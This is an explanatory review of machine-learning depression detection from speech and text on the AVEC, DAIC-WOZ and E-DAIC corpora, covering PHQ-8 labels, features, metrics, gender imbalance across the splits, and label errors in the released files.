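# Automated depression detection from speech and text on the AVEC and DAIC-WOZ datasets: data limits, demographic imbalance and clinical reliability

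## What does an automated depression detector do, and how is it scored?

An automated depression detector uses machine learning to estimate, from a recording or transcript of a person talking, whether that person is depressed and how severely. Much of the research grew out of the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of competitions that gave every team the same recordings and the same prediction target. The standard corpus is DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 English-language interviews conducted by "Ellie", an animated character controlled by a hidden human. An extended version, E-DAIC, has 275 participants.

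Clinicians have reason to want such a tool because interviews and questionnaires take time, and people skip them. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which fewer than 20% of practitioners tracked symptoms systematically while treating depression. Recording speech is cheap and requires almost no extra effort from the patient.

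Each participant talks to Ellie and fills in a short questionnaire. The interviews last from 7 to 35 minutes, according to *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (Bailey and Plumbley, 2020). The detector receives the recording, and its output should match the questionnaire result.

### The target is a questionnaire score

That questionnaire is the PHQ-8. The form, Pfizer's *Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-8)* (1999), asks how often over the past two weeks eight problems have bothered the respondent:

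1. little interest or pleasure in doing things
2. feeling down, depressed or hopeless
3. sleeping badly or too much
4. tiredness or low energy
5. poor appetite or overeating
6. feeling like a failure, or bad about oneself
7. trouble concentrating
8. moving or speaking noticeably slowly, or being unusually restless

Each answer scores 0 (not at all), 1 (several days), 2 (more than half the days) or 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 24. *PHQ-8 Days* gives the usual bands: 0–4 for no significant symptoms, 5–9 mild, 10–14 moderate, 15–19 moderately severe and 20–24 severe. A total of 10 or more usually counts as depressed. Someone who answers 3 for tiredness, 2 each for low mood, sleep and concentration, and 1 for lost interest scores 10 and is classed as depressed. If they had answered "several days" for sleep, they would score 9 and be classed as not depressed.

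Researchers use this score to define two tasks. In classification, the model predicts whether the total is at least 10. In severity estimation, it predicts the total itself. A severity model can do both. For example, *HiMA-MDD* (2026), a system of several language-model agents, predicts the eight answers, adds them up and applies the cut-off of 10.

Both outputs are screening results, not diagnoses. A screening test picks out people who may need a closer look, while a diagnosis is a clinician's judgement that someone has a disorder. In *The PHQ-9*, the paper on the nine-item questionnaire that the PHQ-8 shortens, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams expect clinicians to rule out physical causes, bereavement and past mania before making a diagnosis. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) drew on a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States, of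 whom 17,040 scored 10 or more. Only 49.7% of those high scorers met the questionnaire's own stricter rule for major depressive disorder, which did not involve a psychiatric interview. So when a DAIC-WOZ study calls a participant "depressed", it is safer to read that as "screened positive". By contrast, Bauer and colleagues recorded 267 people during or after inpatient treatment in Germany and took their labels from a structured diagnostic interview.

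### Why speech might carry a signal

Psychiatrists described depressed speech long before anyone could measure it well. Emil Kraepelin wrote in 1921 that "patients speak in a low voice, slowly, hesitatingly, monotonously". Clinicians now regard such speech as part of psychomotor retardation, the slowing of thought and movement that often comes with depression. This slowing could plausibly affect speech because speaking takes both planning and fine muscle control. The eighth PHQ-8 item explicitly covers slow speech.

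Timing is probably the best-supported cue. *Using speech recognition technology to investigate the association between timing-related speech features* (Yamamoto, Takamiya and colleagues, 2020) analysed 972 recordings of ten-minute unstructured conversations in Japanese clinics. Patients with major depression spoke more slowly than healthy controls, paused for longer and took longer to answer. Response time had the strongest correlation with severity on the clinician-rated Hamilton scale, at 0.46, against 0.30 for pauses and −0.38 for speech rate, but it still left about four fifths of the variation in severity unexplained. As a patient's severity changed between recordings, speech rate tended to change with it. The controls were on average 14 years older than the patients with major depression, which should have made the difference in speech rate harder to find, because older people generally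 speak more slowly.

The evidence on pitch is larger but less consistent. *Unraveling the associations between voice pitch and major depressive disorder* (Di, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) compared thousands of Chinese women with recurrent depression against women with no history of it. The patients' pitch was lower and changed more slowly. Associations with depression were replicated in a separate sample for 16 pitch features, and a classifier using the significant features correctly identified 85% of cases and 81% of controls. Interviewers may have asked patients more questions, and more painful ones, which could explain the differences in pitch. Di and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on answers to two routine questions, about weight and date of birth, and found associations in the same direction for 15 and 12 of the 16 features, respectively.

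In *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, Wadle, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues (2024) followed 22 inpatients through several weeks of short selfie videos and found the reverse for pitch variability, which was lower when a patient felt better. They also describe two earlier analyses of one group of patients that produced opposite results, one using read speech and the other conversation. Depressed patients may therefore sound flatter than controls, yet flatness may still be a poor guide to changes in one person's depression.

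Voice quality is an even less reliable marker. Jitter is the tiny irregularity in pitch from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer is the same irregularity in loudness. Listeners hear them as an unsteady or hoarse voice. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, measured both at two German clinics. When participants told a negative story, patients had higher values than controls in Aachen but lower values in Oldenburg. They attribute this reversal to recording conditions. Pause and utterance lengths were consistent across the two sites.

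What people say can also indicate depression. In *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, Močnik, Rehberger and colleagues (2025) pooled 24 reviews and found that the most consistent verbal signs of depression were more first-person pronouns and more negative emotion words. Some reviews also reported absolutist words such as "always" and "never". An interview about someone's life can give more direct evidence, because the participant may mention sleeping badly or feeling hopeless, which is close to reading out a questionnaire answer.

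### From recording to prediction

Processing usually starts by separating the participant's speech from the interviewer's, since the label describes only the participant. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes a typical E-DAIC pipeline, which converts the audio to a standard format, transcribes it with a speech recogniser, runs diarization software to mark who spoke when, and saves a list of utterances with speaker, start time and end time. *SIGMA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then drops the interviewer's turns. This removed a median of 8% of the turns in each E-DAIC transcript, and up to 37% in some sessions, leaving a median of 80 participant utterances.

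From here the acoustic route and the text route part ways.

The oldest acoustic approach is to measure named properties of speech. The extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (eGeMAPS) is a fixed list of measurements covering frequency, energy, spectrum and tempo, which researchers use partly to keep their studies comparable. Some of the measurements are only rough proxies. For example, Wadle and colleagues approximate pauses by the average length of stretches in which the vocal folds are not vibrating, but these stretches also include sounds such as "s". Other common features are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a handful of numbers that summarise the timbre of a short slice of sound.

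A mel-spectrogram keeps more detail. It is a grid with time along one side and frequency bands along the other, and each cell holds the energy in one band at one moment. The bands are spaced roughly according to how people perceive pitch. DepAudioNet, a well-known entry in the 2016 AVEC competition, used these grids as input, and Bailey and Plumbley rebuilt it. Their version slides a 64-millisecond window along the audio, measures 40 frequency bands in each window, and passes 120 windows at a time (a little under four seconds of speech) to a neural network. They also built a variant that takes the raw waveform and learns its own filters.

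Newer systems use an encoder, a large network such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM that has already learned general patterns of speech from unlabelled audio. Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, run WavLM over every participant utterance in DAIC-WOZ and get 1,024 numbers from each of its layers. A small trainable part learns how much weight to give each layer and each utterance, combines them into one vector for the interview, and turns that vector into a probability. WavLM itself stays frozen, since training it on only 102 interviews would make little sense when it has far more adjustable parameters than that many labels could determine. Bauer and colleagues use a simpler method with wav2vec 2.0. They match each snippet of speech to the nearest of a set of reference sounds, count the matches, and give the resulting histogram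 to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. The numbers an encoder produces are harder to interpret than a feature such as the length of a pause.

Text-based detectors often work in a similar way. Kang and colleagues pass each participant turn through RoBERTa, a language model that turns a passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) reflecting its content. They then average the embeddings across each interview's roughly 57 turns and train one small classifier on the averages.

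The alternative is to ask a large language model to fill in the questionnaire from the transcript. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tried this on all 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews with 11 open models, varying the wording, answer format and scoring rule to make 880 set-ups. The results depended on details that should not matter. For example, reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of participants flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

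A language model can also give a probability instead of a single answer. *DepressLLM* (2025) does this with the PHQ-9, whose total runs from 0 to 27. The model assigns a probability to every possible total, and the probability of depression, P, is the sum of the probabilities for totals at or above the cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 and the model puts 65% of its probability on totals of 10 or more, P is 0.65. The method also gives a confidence, 2 × |P − 0.5|, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.30 in this example.

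Fusion means combining the routes. In late fusion, each model produces its own probability, and the final score is a weighted average of these. Kang and colleagues combine WavLM for sound, RoBERTa for words, and a simple model that uses 24 measurements of conversational timing, such as turn lengths, silences within turns and the delay before each answer. They chose the weights on the development set, the interviews used for tuning a model, and the best were 0.7 for timing, 0.3 for words and zero for sound. Researchers keep back a separate test set to measure the finished model once.

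Tang and colleagues fuse words, audio and video earlier, letting them influence one another while the network is still encoding them. In principle, a hesitant tone could then change how the network processes an answer. In practice this hardly happened, and almost all the predictions stayed the same when they shuffled the audio or the video. They measured agreement with the true PHQ-8 total on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. On the E-DAIC test set, text alone scored 0.746, all three streams together scored 0.762, and audio alone scored 0.002.

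A "multimodal" system trained on these corpora may be, for most purposes, a text model. The pitch results from China suggest that the voice may still carry some information about depression, and Kang and colleagues warn that their acoustic model may have performed poorly because of their particular set-up.

### Scoring a yes/no answer

Finally, the model compares each person's probability or score with a threshold and flags everyone above it. Suppose 100 people take the test, 30 of whom are depressed, and the model flags 21 of the 30 who are depressed and 14 of the 70 who are not, for a total of 35.

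- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right: 21 + 56 out of 100, or 0.77.
- Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of depressed people the model flags: 21 of 30, or 0.70.
- Specificity is the share of non-depressed people it leaves unflagged: 56 of 70, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are in fact depressed: 21 of 35, or 0.60. Medical papers use the term positive predictive value.
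- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (0.60 × 0.70) / (0.60 + 0.70), or 0.65. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model cannot buy a high F1 with one of them alone.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of that figure and the F1 for the non-depressed class (0.83), so 0.74.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one: 0.50.

Now take a "detector" that flags nobody, and another that flags everybody.

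| | Flags nobody | Flags everybody | Invented detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Precision | undefined | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| F1, depressed class | 0 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Flagging nobody is 70% accurate, only seven points below a detector that does find some of the depressed people. J is 0 for flagging nobody, for flagging everybody and, on average, for a coin toss. People tend to take too little care with F1. Flagging everybody gives an F1 of 0.46 on the depressed class without using the recording, so a paper that reports 0.50 for that class has not shown much. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which contains the same information as J on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

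All these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the share of all possible pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person (2,100 pairs in this example) in which the depressed person has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Two models can rank people about equally well and still flag very different numbers of them as depressed. Lin compares typical set-ups of two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, whose AUROCs were 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people, 30 of them depressed, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30. Mistral would flag 80 and miss one. J is about 0.42 for Qwen and 0.24 for Mistral. Mistral's scores ran too high, so most people cleared the cut-off of 10.

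A detector's score depends on the recordings used as well as the measure. The fused system of Kang and colleagues reached a macro-F1 of 0.804 on the 33 development interviews and 0.669 on the 45 test interviews. Some drop is normal, because they had chosen the weights and threshold to suit the development set. The test score is also imprecise because it covers so few people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.81.

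### Scoring a severity estimate

The usual measure for severity is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and true total. If a model predicts 8 for someone who scored 12 and 5 for someone who scored 3, the MAE is 3 points. Many papers also report the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors.

Tang and colleagues report an MAE of 3.30 on the E-DAIC test set, lower than any earlier result they found. Their root mean square error was 4.13 points, against about 6.4 for the audio-only version, which did little more than predict the average for everyone. But an average error of 3.30 points on a 24-point scale is still large enough to put many people on the wrong side of the cut-off. The model also pulled its predictions towards the middle, overestimating people who scored 0–4 by 2.4 points on average and underestimating those who scored 10–19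 by about as much. As a result, its sensitivity at the cut-off of 10 was only 0.59, despite a specificity of 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.89. Averaged over five training runs, its predictions missed 10 of the 21 people who had screened positive, including three who had scored between 16 and 19.

### Scoring fairness between groups

Every measure above can also be worked out for women and men separately, or for younger and older people, and then one has to decide what should be equal. Three criteria recur:

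- Equal flagging rates, or statistical parity: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates, or equalised odds: sensitivity is the same in each group, and so is specificity.
- Equal meaning of a given score, or sufficiency: people with the same score are equally likely to be depressed, whichever group they belong to.

These fairness criteria conflict whenever depression is more common in one group. Suppose 40 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are depressed, and the hypothetical detector has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80 for both groups. The error rates are equal, yet the detector flags 40 women and 30 men, and 70% of the flagged women are depressed compared with only 47% of the flagged men. Raising the threshold for women until the flagging rates match would make the detector miss more depressed women.

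## What is in the AVEC and DAIC corpora, and who was recorded?

DAIC-WOZ has a gender imbalance in depression. Among the interviews that researchers normally use for training, 39% of the women and 22% of the men count as depressed, which is only 17 women and 14 men.

The AVEC organisers released two unrelated groups of depression recordings. For the 2013 and 2014 challenges, they used recordings of German speakers doing tasks at a computer. From 2016, they used interviews from Los Angeles, first DAIC-WOZ (2016 and 2017) and then E-DAIC (2019).

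### The German recordings

The German recordings have no interviewer; people followed on-screen instructions in front of a webcam and microphone. In the 2013 version they counted, read aloud and told a story from their own past, among other tasks. The parent collection has 340 clips of 292 people aged 18 to 63 (average 31.5), some of whom came back for up to four sessions, two weeks apart. The organisers took 150 clips and divided them equally into training, development and test sets. For 2014 they kept only two short tasks, which gave 300 clips. People read part of the fable "The North Wind and the Sun" and answered a question, for example about a sad childhood memory.

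The labels come from the BDI-II, which has 21 items and runs from 0 to 63, so an average error on these recordings is not equivalent to the same error on the PHQ-8. The design has a clear advantage over an interview because everyone reads the same fable, so a model cannot learn from differences in what people say and must rely on the voice or the face. However, reading a fable to a webcam is very different from talking to a doctor as a patient.

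### Ellie's hidden operator

Researchers at the Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California (USC) collected the Los Angeles interviews to help develop software that could interview people and detect signs of distress. *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014) introduced the full collection, which covers anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) as well as depression. DAIC-WOZ is the part with the hidden operator, who sat in another room. "WOZ" stands for Wizard of Oz, the usual name for experiments of this kind.

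The operator worked from a fixed script. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, count 191 possible prompts. Some are general questions, such as what the participant is like after too little sleep. Others express sympathy or surprise, invite the participant to go on, or are listening noises like "uh huh". In the training transcripts, Ellie uses 232 different words and the participants use 5,858.

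A fixed script makes the interviews comparable, but they still differ because the operator decided what Ellie said next. If a participant mentioned a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie would ask when it happened and whether they still went to therapy. Ellie's words alone can therefore give clues to the participant's label.

Participants wore a head-mounted microphone, and USC supplies the audio at 16 kHz. The interviews average 16 minutes and total about 50 hours. According to the corpus manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, a little of Ellie's voice leaks into the participant's channel, and staff replaced identifying speech with zeros and marked the transcript to protect people's identities. Anyone measuring pauses has to skip those stretches, or the software will count them as silences.

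### The participants

The participants were US armed forces veterans and members of the general public from Greater Los Angeles, and they spoke North American English. They were neither a random sample of the population nor clinic patients. About 30% of them counted as depressed, with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more, compared with 8.6% of respondents in the large US telephone survey.

Bailey and Plumbley describe 57 participants as "diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder or depression", but 57 is the number who screened positive on the PHQ-8.

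Most participants had low scores. Valstar, Ringeval and colleagues (2016), in *AVEC 2016*, give an average of 6.67 for the training and development sets combined, with a standard deviation of 5.75. They also calculate that a model that ignores the recording and predicts the average for everyone has a mean absolute error of 4.74 points, which is a useful baseline for any severity estimate on this corpus.

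USC withholds the raw video of participants for ethical reasons. Researchers instead get measurements taken from it, such as the positions of 68 points on the face, gaze direction, head angle and facial muscle activity. Burdisso and colleagues report that USC also removed or anonymised names, ages and professions.

The label files for training and development list an identification number, gender, the PHQ-8 total, the answers to the eight questions and a depressed/not-depressed flag. They have no field for age, ethnicity, education, first language or military service, so researchers cannot check whether a detector works as well for veterans as for civilians, or for people of 60 as for people of 25. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) restricts its fairness analysis to gender for this reason. The AVEC organisers evidently had the participants'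 ages, since they balanced the E-DAIC sets by age, but did not release them.

### Women, men and the three sets

The organisers divided the 189 interviews into 107 for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing. They withheld the test labels so that nobody could tune a model to them, and the test set's file gave only identification numbers and gender.

Bailey and Plumbley counted women and men by label in the first two sets. Lin counts 87 women and 102 men in the whole corpus, and 57 of these 189 people are depressed. Subtracting Bailey and Plumbley's counts from Lin's leaves 24 women and 23 men in the test set, 14 of them depressed. *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026) also reports 14 depressed people there.

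The results in *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews* imply that those 14 were 7 men and 7 women. Its model identified every depressed man in the test set, had a specificity of 0.81 for men, and about 70% of the men it flagged were depressed. With 23 men in the set, those figures fit only if 7 were depressed and 16 were not. That leaves 7 depressed women, which matches the reported sensitivity for women of 0.14, or one in seven.

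| Set | Depressed women | Depressed men | All depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 31 of 107 (29%) |
| Development | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 12 of 35 (34%) |
| Test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Whole corpus | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) | 57 of 189 (30%) |

The difference in depression rates between women and men is 16 percentage points in the training set and almost zero in the test set. A model that learns to treat a female voice as a sign of depression could therefore score slightly higher on the development set, where most papers report their results, but gain nothing on the test set. Bailey and Plumbley warn that the imbalance can inflate reported performance.

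The imbalance may not reflect a real difference between women and men in Los Angeles. Across all 189 participants, Lin found that women's PHQ-8 scores were only 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.18). The gap is much larger in the training set, probably partly because of how the organisers happened to divide the interviews.

Papers also differ on how many women took part. *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets for Mental Health* (Mancini, Tanevska and colleagues, 2024) describes DAIC-WOZ as 54% female and 35% depressed, whereas Lin's counts make it 46% female and 30% depressed. The development set, which is the smallest, has 19 women among 35 people (54%), and 12 of the 35 are depressed (34%). Mancini and colleagues appear to have used the figures for this set to describe the whole corpus, which has more men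 than women.

### E-DAIC adds 86 interviews without an operator

*AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) added interviews in which software controlled Ellie without human help. This brought the total to 275 participants and 73 hours, with 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing.

According to the manual, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *E-DAIC Depression Database*, a person controlled Ellie in sessions 300 to 492 (189 interviews) and software did so in sessions 600 to 718 (86 interviews). All 56 test interviews were run by software. The other 30 software-run interviews are in the training and development sets, along with the 189 older interviews run by a person. Papers sometimes get this wrong. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, describe the E-DAIC interviewer as fully automatic,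 but software ran fewer than a third of the sessions.

The training and development sets of E-DAIC contain all of DAIC-WOZ, including its 47 test interviews. A model trained on E-DAIC has therefore probably been trained on many of those test interviews, and a high score on them would be very weak evidence that it works on new people.

The overlap may also explain how the withheld DAIC-WOZ test labels became available. The E-DAIC files give PHQ-8 totals for the older sessions, so anyone with both corpora can look up the missing scores. In 2024, Burdisso and colleagues still described the labels as unavailable, but Kang and colleagues and Lin both used them in 2026.

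Ringeval and colleagues chose an all-software test set to find out whether severity estimates would hold up without the operator, who might have been steering conversations towards topics that made depression easier to spot. But the participants changed too. Only 18 of the 86 people whom the software interviewed were women, so women make up at most 32% of the 56 people in the E-DAIC test set and at least 40% of the other two sets combined. The organisers aimed to preserve the gender distribution across the three sets, but they could not have done so exactly with these participants. If a model does worse on the E-DAIC test set, the cause could be the missing operator, the larger share of men, or other differences between the participants.

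The added interviews included few people with severe depression. Ali, Fouda and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health*, count 122 E-DAIC participants with scores of 0–4, 67 with 5–9, 43 with 10–14, 33 with 15–19 and only 10 with 20 or more. Those ten are spread over three sets, so there is hardly any evidence on how well a detector recognises the people who most need help. E-DAIC also adds PTSD scores; 87 participants screened positive for PTSD and 86 for depression.

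The transcripts changed as well. DAIC-WOZ has manual transcripts of both speakers, while E-DAIC has only the participant's side, transcribed by Google's speech recogniser. Researchers who want Ellie's questions have to recover them from the audio. Watawana and colleagues did this with another recogniser, WhisperX, and its transcripts of the participants' speech differed from the supplied ones by 15.3% of words. They call this an error rate, but it measures disagreement between two recognisers, since the supplied transcripts were also automatic. Ellie's reconstructed lines can be odd. In one of their examples, Ellie apparently tells the participant "Thanks for watching!", a phrase normally used at the end of online videos.

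### Faults in the recordings

USC's numbering runs from 300 to 492 but skips four sessions (342, 394, 398 and 460) that the staff left out for technical reasons. Several of the remaining 189 have problems of their own. The DAIC-WOZ manual lists some of these, and *Integrating Large Language Models into a Tri-Modal Architecture for Automated Depression Classification* (2024) adds others:

- Every audio file opens with research assistants talking before the interview starts.
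- In sessions 373 and 444 a member of staff walks in, once to fix a technical problem and once to help turn off a ringing phone. Each interruption lasts more than a minute.
- The transcripts of sessions 451, 458 and 480 lack Ellie's turns.
- The transcripts of sessions 318, 321, 341 and 362 are out of step with the audio.
- In session 402 the video stops about two minutes early, so the facial measurements do too.

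A transcript that is out of step with the audio doesn't affect a text model. But an acoustic model usually relies on the transcript's time stamps to cut out the participant's speech, so a shift of half a minute gives it the wrong speech. The-Obstacle-Is-The-Way's *DAIC-WOZ transcript preprocessing*, a technical note on a cleaning program that Bailey and Plumbley published, lists corrections of 34.3 seconds for session 318, 16.9 for 362, 6.2 for 341 and 3.8 for 321. The missing turns mainly affect models that use Ellie's questions or measure how long a participant takes to answer.

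The repairs also differ, so two papers that report results on DAIC-WOZ may have used slightly different recordings. For session 373, the cleaning program starts cutting at 6:35, although USC notes an interruption from about 5:52. The 2024 paper shifted the time stamps and typed out Ellie's missing lines by hand. Kang and colleagues dropped ten faulty sessions and report 180 remaining, though 189 minus ten is 179. A difference of one interview could matter because their test set has only 14 depressed people.

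### Wrong and shifting labels

Participant 409 scored exactly 10 on the PHQ-8, which should count as depressed, but the released file flags this person as not depressed. This error almost certainly explains why some papers count 30 depressed people in the training set and others count 31. Burdisso and colleagues have 30, and Bailey and Plumbley, whose program corrects the flag, have 31. Both papers count 12 in the development set, so the extra person has to be in the training set. Lin compared the flags with the scores for all 189 participants and found just one mismatch.

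The depression flags in E-DAIC are considerably less reliable. Ali and colleagues found 20 participants who scored 10 or more but were flagged as not depressed, and published their session numbers. Going by the flags, 66 of the 275 participants (24%) are depressed, compared with 86 (31%) when the cut-off is applied to the scores. Lin reports only six mismatches among the same 275 people. The two lists agree on the software-run interviews, with five mismatches each. For the older sessions, Ali and colleagues list 15 and Lin lists one, most likely because Lin took those flags from the original DAIC-WOZ files. If so, 14 correct flags became wrong when USC compiled the extended version.

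The labels also seem to have changed between the first two DAIC-WOZ challenges. The 2016 baseline systems of Valstar and colleagues had sensitivities of 0.857 and 0.428 on the development set, which correspond to 6 and 3 of 7 depressed people. On the test set, their sensitivities were 0.889 and 0.778, or 8 and 7 of 9. The development set now contains 12 depressed people and the test set 14, so five people in each set must have been relabelled from "not depressed" to "depressed". F1 scores from the 2016 challenge are therefore not comparable with later ones.

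Sources also differ on the cut-off score for depression. The DAIC-WOZ manual sets it at 10 or more, but Mancini and colleagues point out that the original 2014 paper did not explain how scores were converted into depression flags, and that Yang and colleagues (2023) counted only scores above 10 as depressed. Bailey and Plumbley describe one class as scores below 10 and the other as scores above 10, which leaves out a score of exactly 10. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews* gives its cut-off as "above 10" in one place and "10 or more" in another, though its results fit the second.

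Researchers can avoid most of these problems by ignoring the flags, computing the label from the score and stating the rule. Newcomers may not know to do this, which is why Mancini and colleagues use DAIC-WOZ as a cautionary case study. They know of no way to report an error to USC or get a corrected version, so each research group has to find the faults for itself. They want datasets to have a channel for corrections, and they argue that collecting balanced data from the start works better than adjusting for imbalance afterwards. They follow the case study with a checklist covering consent, security, privacy, accountability, diversity, data quality and type of speech, which they apply to 36 papers on speech datasets for mental health and neurological disorders.

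Their complaint about corrections is stronger than their complaint about gender balance. The overall split between women and men is close to even, and the totals they quote don't show the imbalance that matters, which is the higher rate of depression among women in the training set. The wrong flags in E-DAIC change the label of nearly a quarter of its depressed participants, and a corrected file would fix them quickly.

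### Access and size

Academics and other non-profit researchers can apply for both corpora by signing a form and using an academic email address. Companies cannot get them because of the terms on which participants gave consent, according to the download page, USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *DAIC-WOZ Database*. The institute's *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* prohibits users from using the data commercially or passing any part of it to a third party, and allows the institute to change the terms at any time.

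Lin took these terms to mean that transcripts had to stay on a local computer, which ruled out the largest commercial language models and limited the study to open models of up to 21 billion parameters. But Ali and colleagues, who had USC's approval to use the corpus, ran the interviews through online services from Google, OpenAI and others. Results from the strongest models may therefore come disproportionately from groups that read the licence more loosely.

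The restrictions are easy to defend because people talk in these interviews about trauma, therapy and their families, and a voice is hard to anonymise without destroying what acoustic researchers want to study. But the restrictions also help keep the corpora small, because research groups cannot pool corrected copies or publish an enlarged version. Adding people means bringing each of them in for an interview and a questionnaire, then transcribing the conversation and removing identifying details. The 2019 extension added 86 people. Some of the German participants came back several times, so there are fewer people than clips in the German recordings.

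Larger collections exist, such as the recordings of thousands of Chinese women in the pitch study by Di and colleagues. DAIC-WOZ became the standard because academics anywhere could apply for it, it had fixed training and test sets, and it included audio, transcripts and facial measurements from the same conversation. Burdisso and colleagues estimate that the papers describing it have more than 1,000 citations. Many of the systems in that literature were trained on examples of depressed speech from the same 31 people.

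## Do the labels measure depression?

A model trained on DAIC-WOZ learns to predict questionnaire answers. Whether it also learns to detect depression depends on how well those answers agree with a clinician's diagnosis. The corpus contains no such diagnoses, so the evidence on that agreement comes from other samples.

### Agreement with a diagnostic interview

Most of this evidence concerns the PHQ-9, which has the same questions as the PHQ-8 plus one about thoughts of death and self-harm. Leaving that question out makes almost no difference. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2019) pooled 54 studies with 16,742 participants and found a correlation of 0.996 between the two total scores. At the cut-off of 10, the PHQ-8 was 0.02 less sensitive and 0.01 more specific than the PHQ-9 when compared against semi-structured interviews.

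Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, compared PHQ-9 scores with diagnostic interviews for 44,503 people in 100 studies. The results depended on the type of interview. Semi-structured interviews are meant for trained clinicians and come closest to an ordinary diagnosis. Fully structured interviews need no clinical judgement, so lay interviewers can run them. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) is a brief fully structured interview that its designers meant to err toward including too many people.

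The table shows how accurate the PHQ-9 is against each type at a cut-off of 10, and the results that accuracy would produce in a group of 1,000 people, 300 of whom are depressed.

| Interview | Sensitivity | Specificity | Depressed, labelled not depressed | Not depressed, labelled depressed | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-structured | 0.85 | 0.85 | 45 | 105 | 15% |
| Fully structured | 0.64 | 0.88 | 108 | 84 | 19% |
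| MINI | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78 | 77 | 16% |

Negeri and colleagues attribute the two lower sensitivities to the interviews, which diagnose depression in many people who don't have it. The best of the three estimates is therefore 15%.

In DAIC-WOZ, 30% of participants screened positive, but the share who were depressed was probably lower. If the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity were also 0.85 there, the true figure would be about 21%. About 28 of the 189 labels would be wrong, including those of 22 of the 57 people labelled depressed. This estimate is rough because accuracy varied a lot between studies, and it may understate the errors. The meta-analysis excluded people from psychiatric settings, and specificity rose to 0.89 among those confirmed to have no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, whereas some DAIC-WOZ participants talk to Ellie about their diagnosis and therapy.

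Wrong labels also limit how well a score measures a model's ability to detect depression. If a perfect diagnostician assessed the 1,000 people in the table and we scored the diagnoses against the questionnaire, the diagnostician would diagnose depression in only 255 of the 360 people it labelled depressed, and the F1 for that class would be 0.77. A model could score higher only through luck or by predicting some of the questionnaire's mistakes.

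Re-scoring the interviews gives the labels some support. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) introduced Explain-DAIC, a set of annotations that scores the eight symptoms again from what participants said in the interviews. The new totals correlate at 0.985 with the originals, and only 6 of 189 people would change class. This is not an independent check, because the annotators used the participants' own questionnaire answers as a reference.

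Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Frequency-Time Dual Domain Evaluation on Depression Diagnosis*, argue that a single PHQ-8 threshold is not rigorous enough, and give this as one reason their voice model had an F1 of 0.63 on DAIC-WOZ but 0.87 on MODMA, a Chinese corpus with psychiatrists' diagnoses. I doubt the labels explain much of that gap, because when *ParaCalib* (2026) applied a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 to MODMA, only one of the 52 participants changed class. But MODMA compares diagnosed patients with healthy controls, so it probably includes few borderline people, on whom a questionnaire and a doctor would disagree.

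### What the cut-off discards

The cut-off puts scores of 9 and 10 in different classes, and scores of 10 and 24 in the same one. A classifier therefore has to separate two people with nearly identical scores, while distinguishing between two people with very different scores does not improve its measured accuracy if both are above the cut-off or both are below it.

Ali and colleagues found that half of the E-DAIC participants who screened positive scored between 10 and 14, close to the cutoff.

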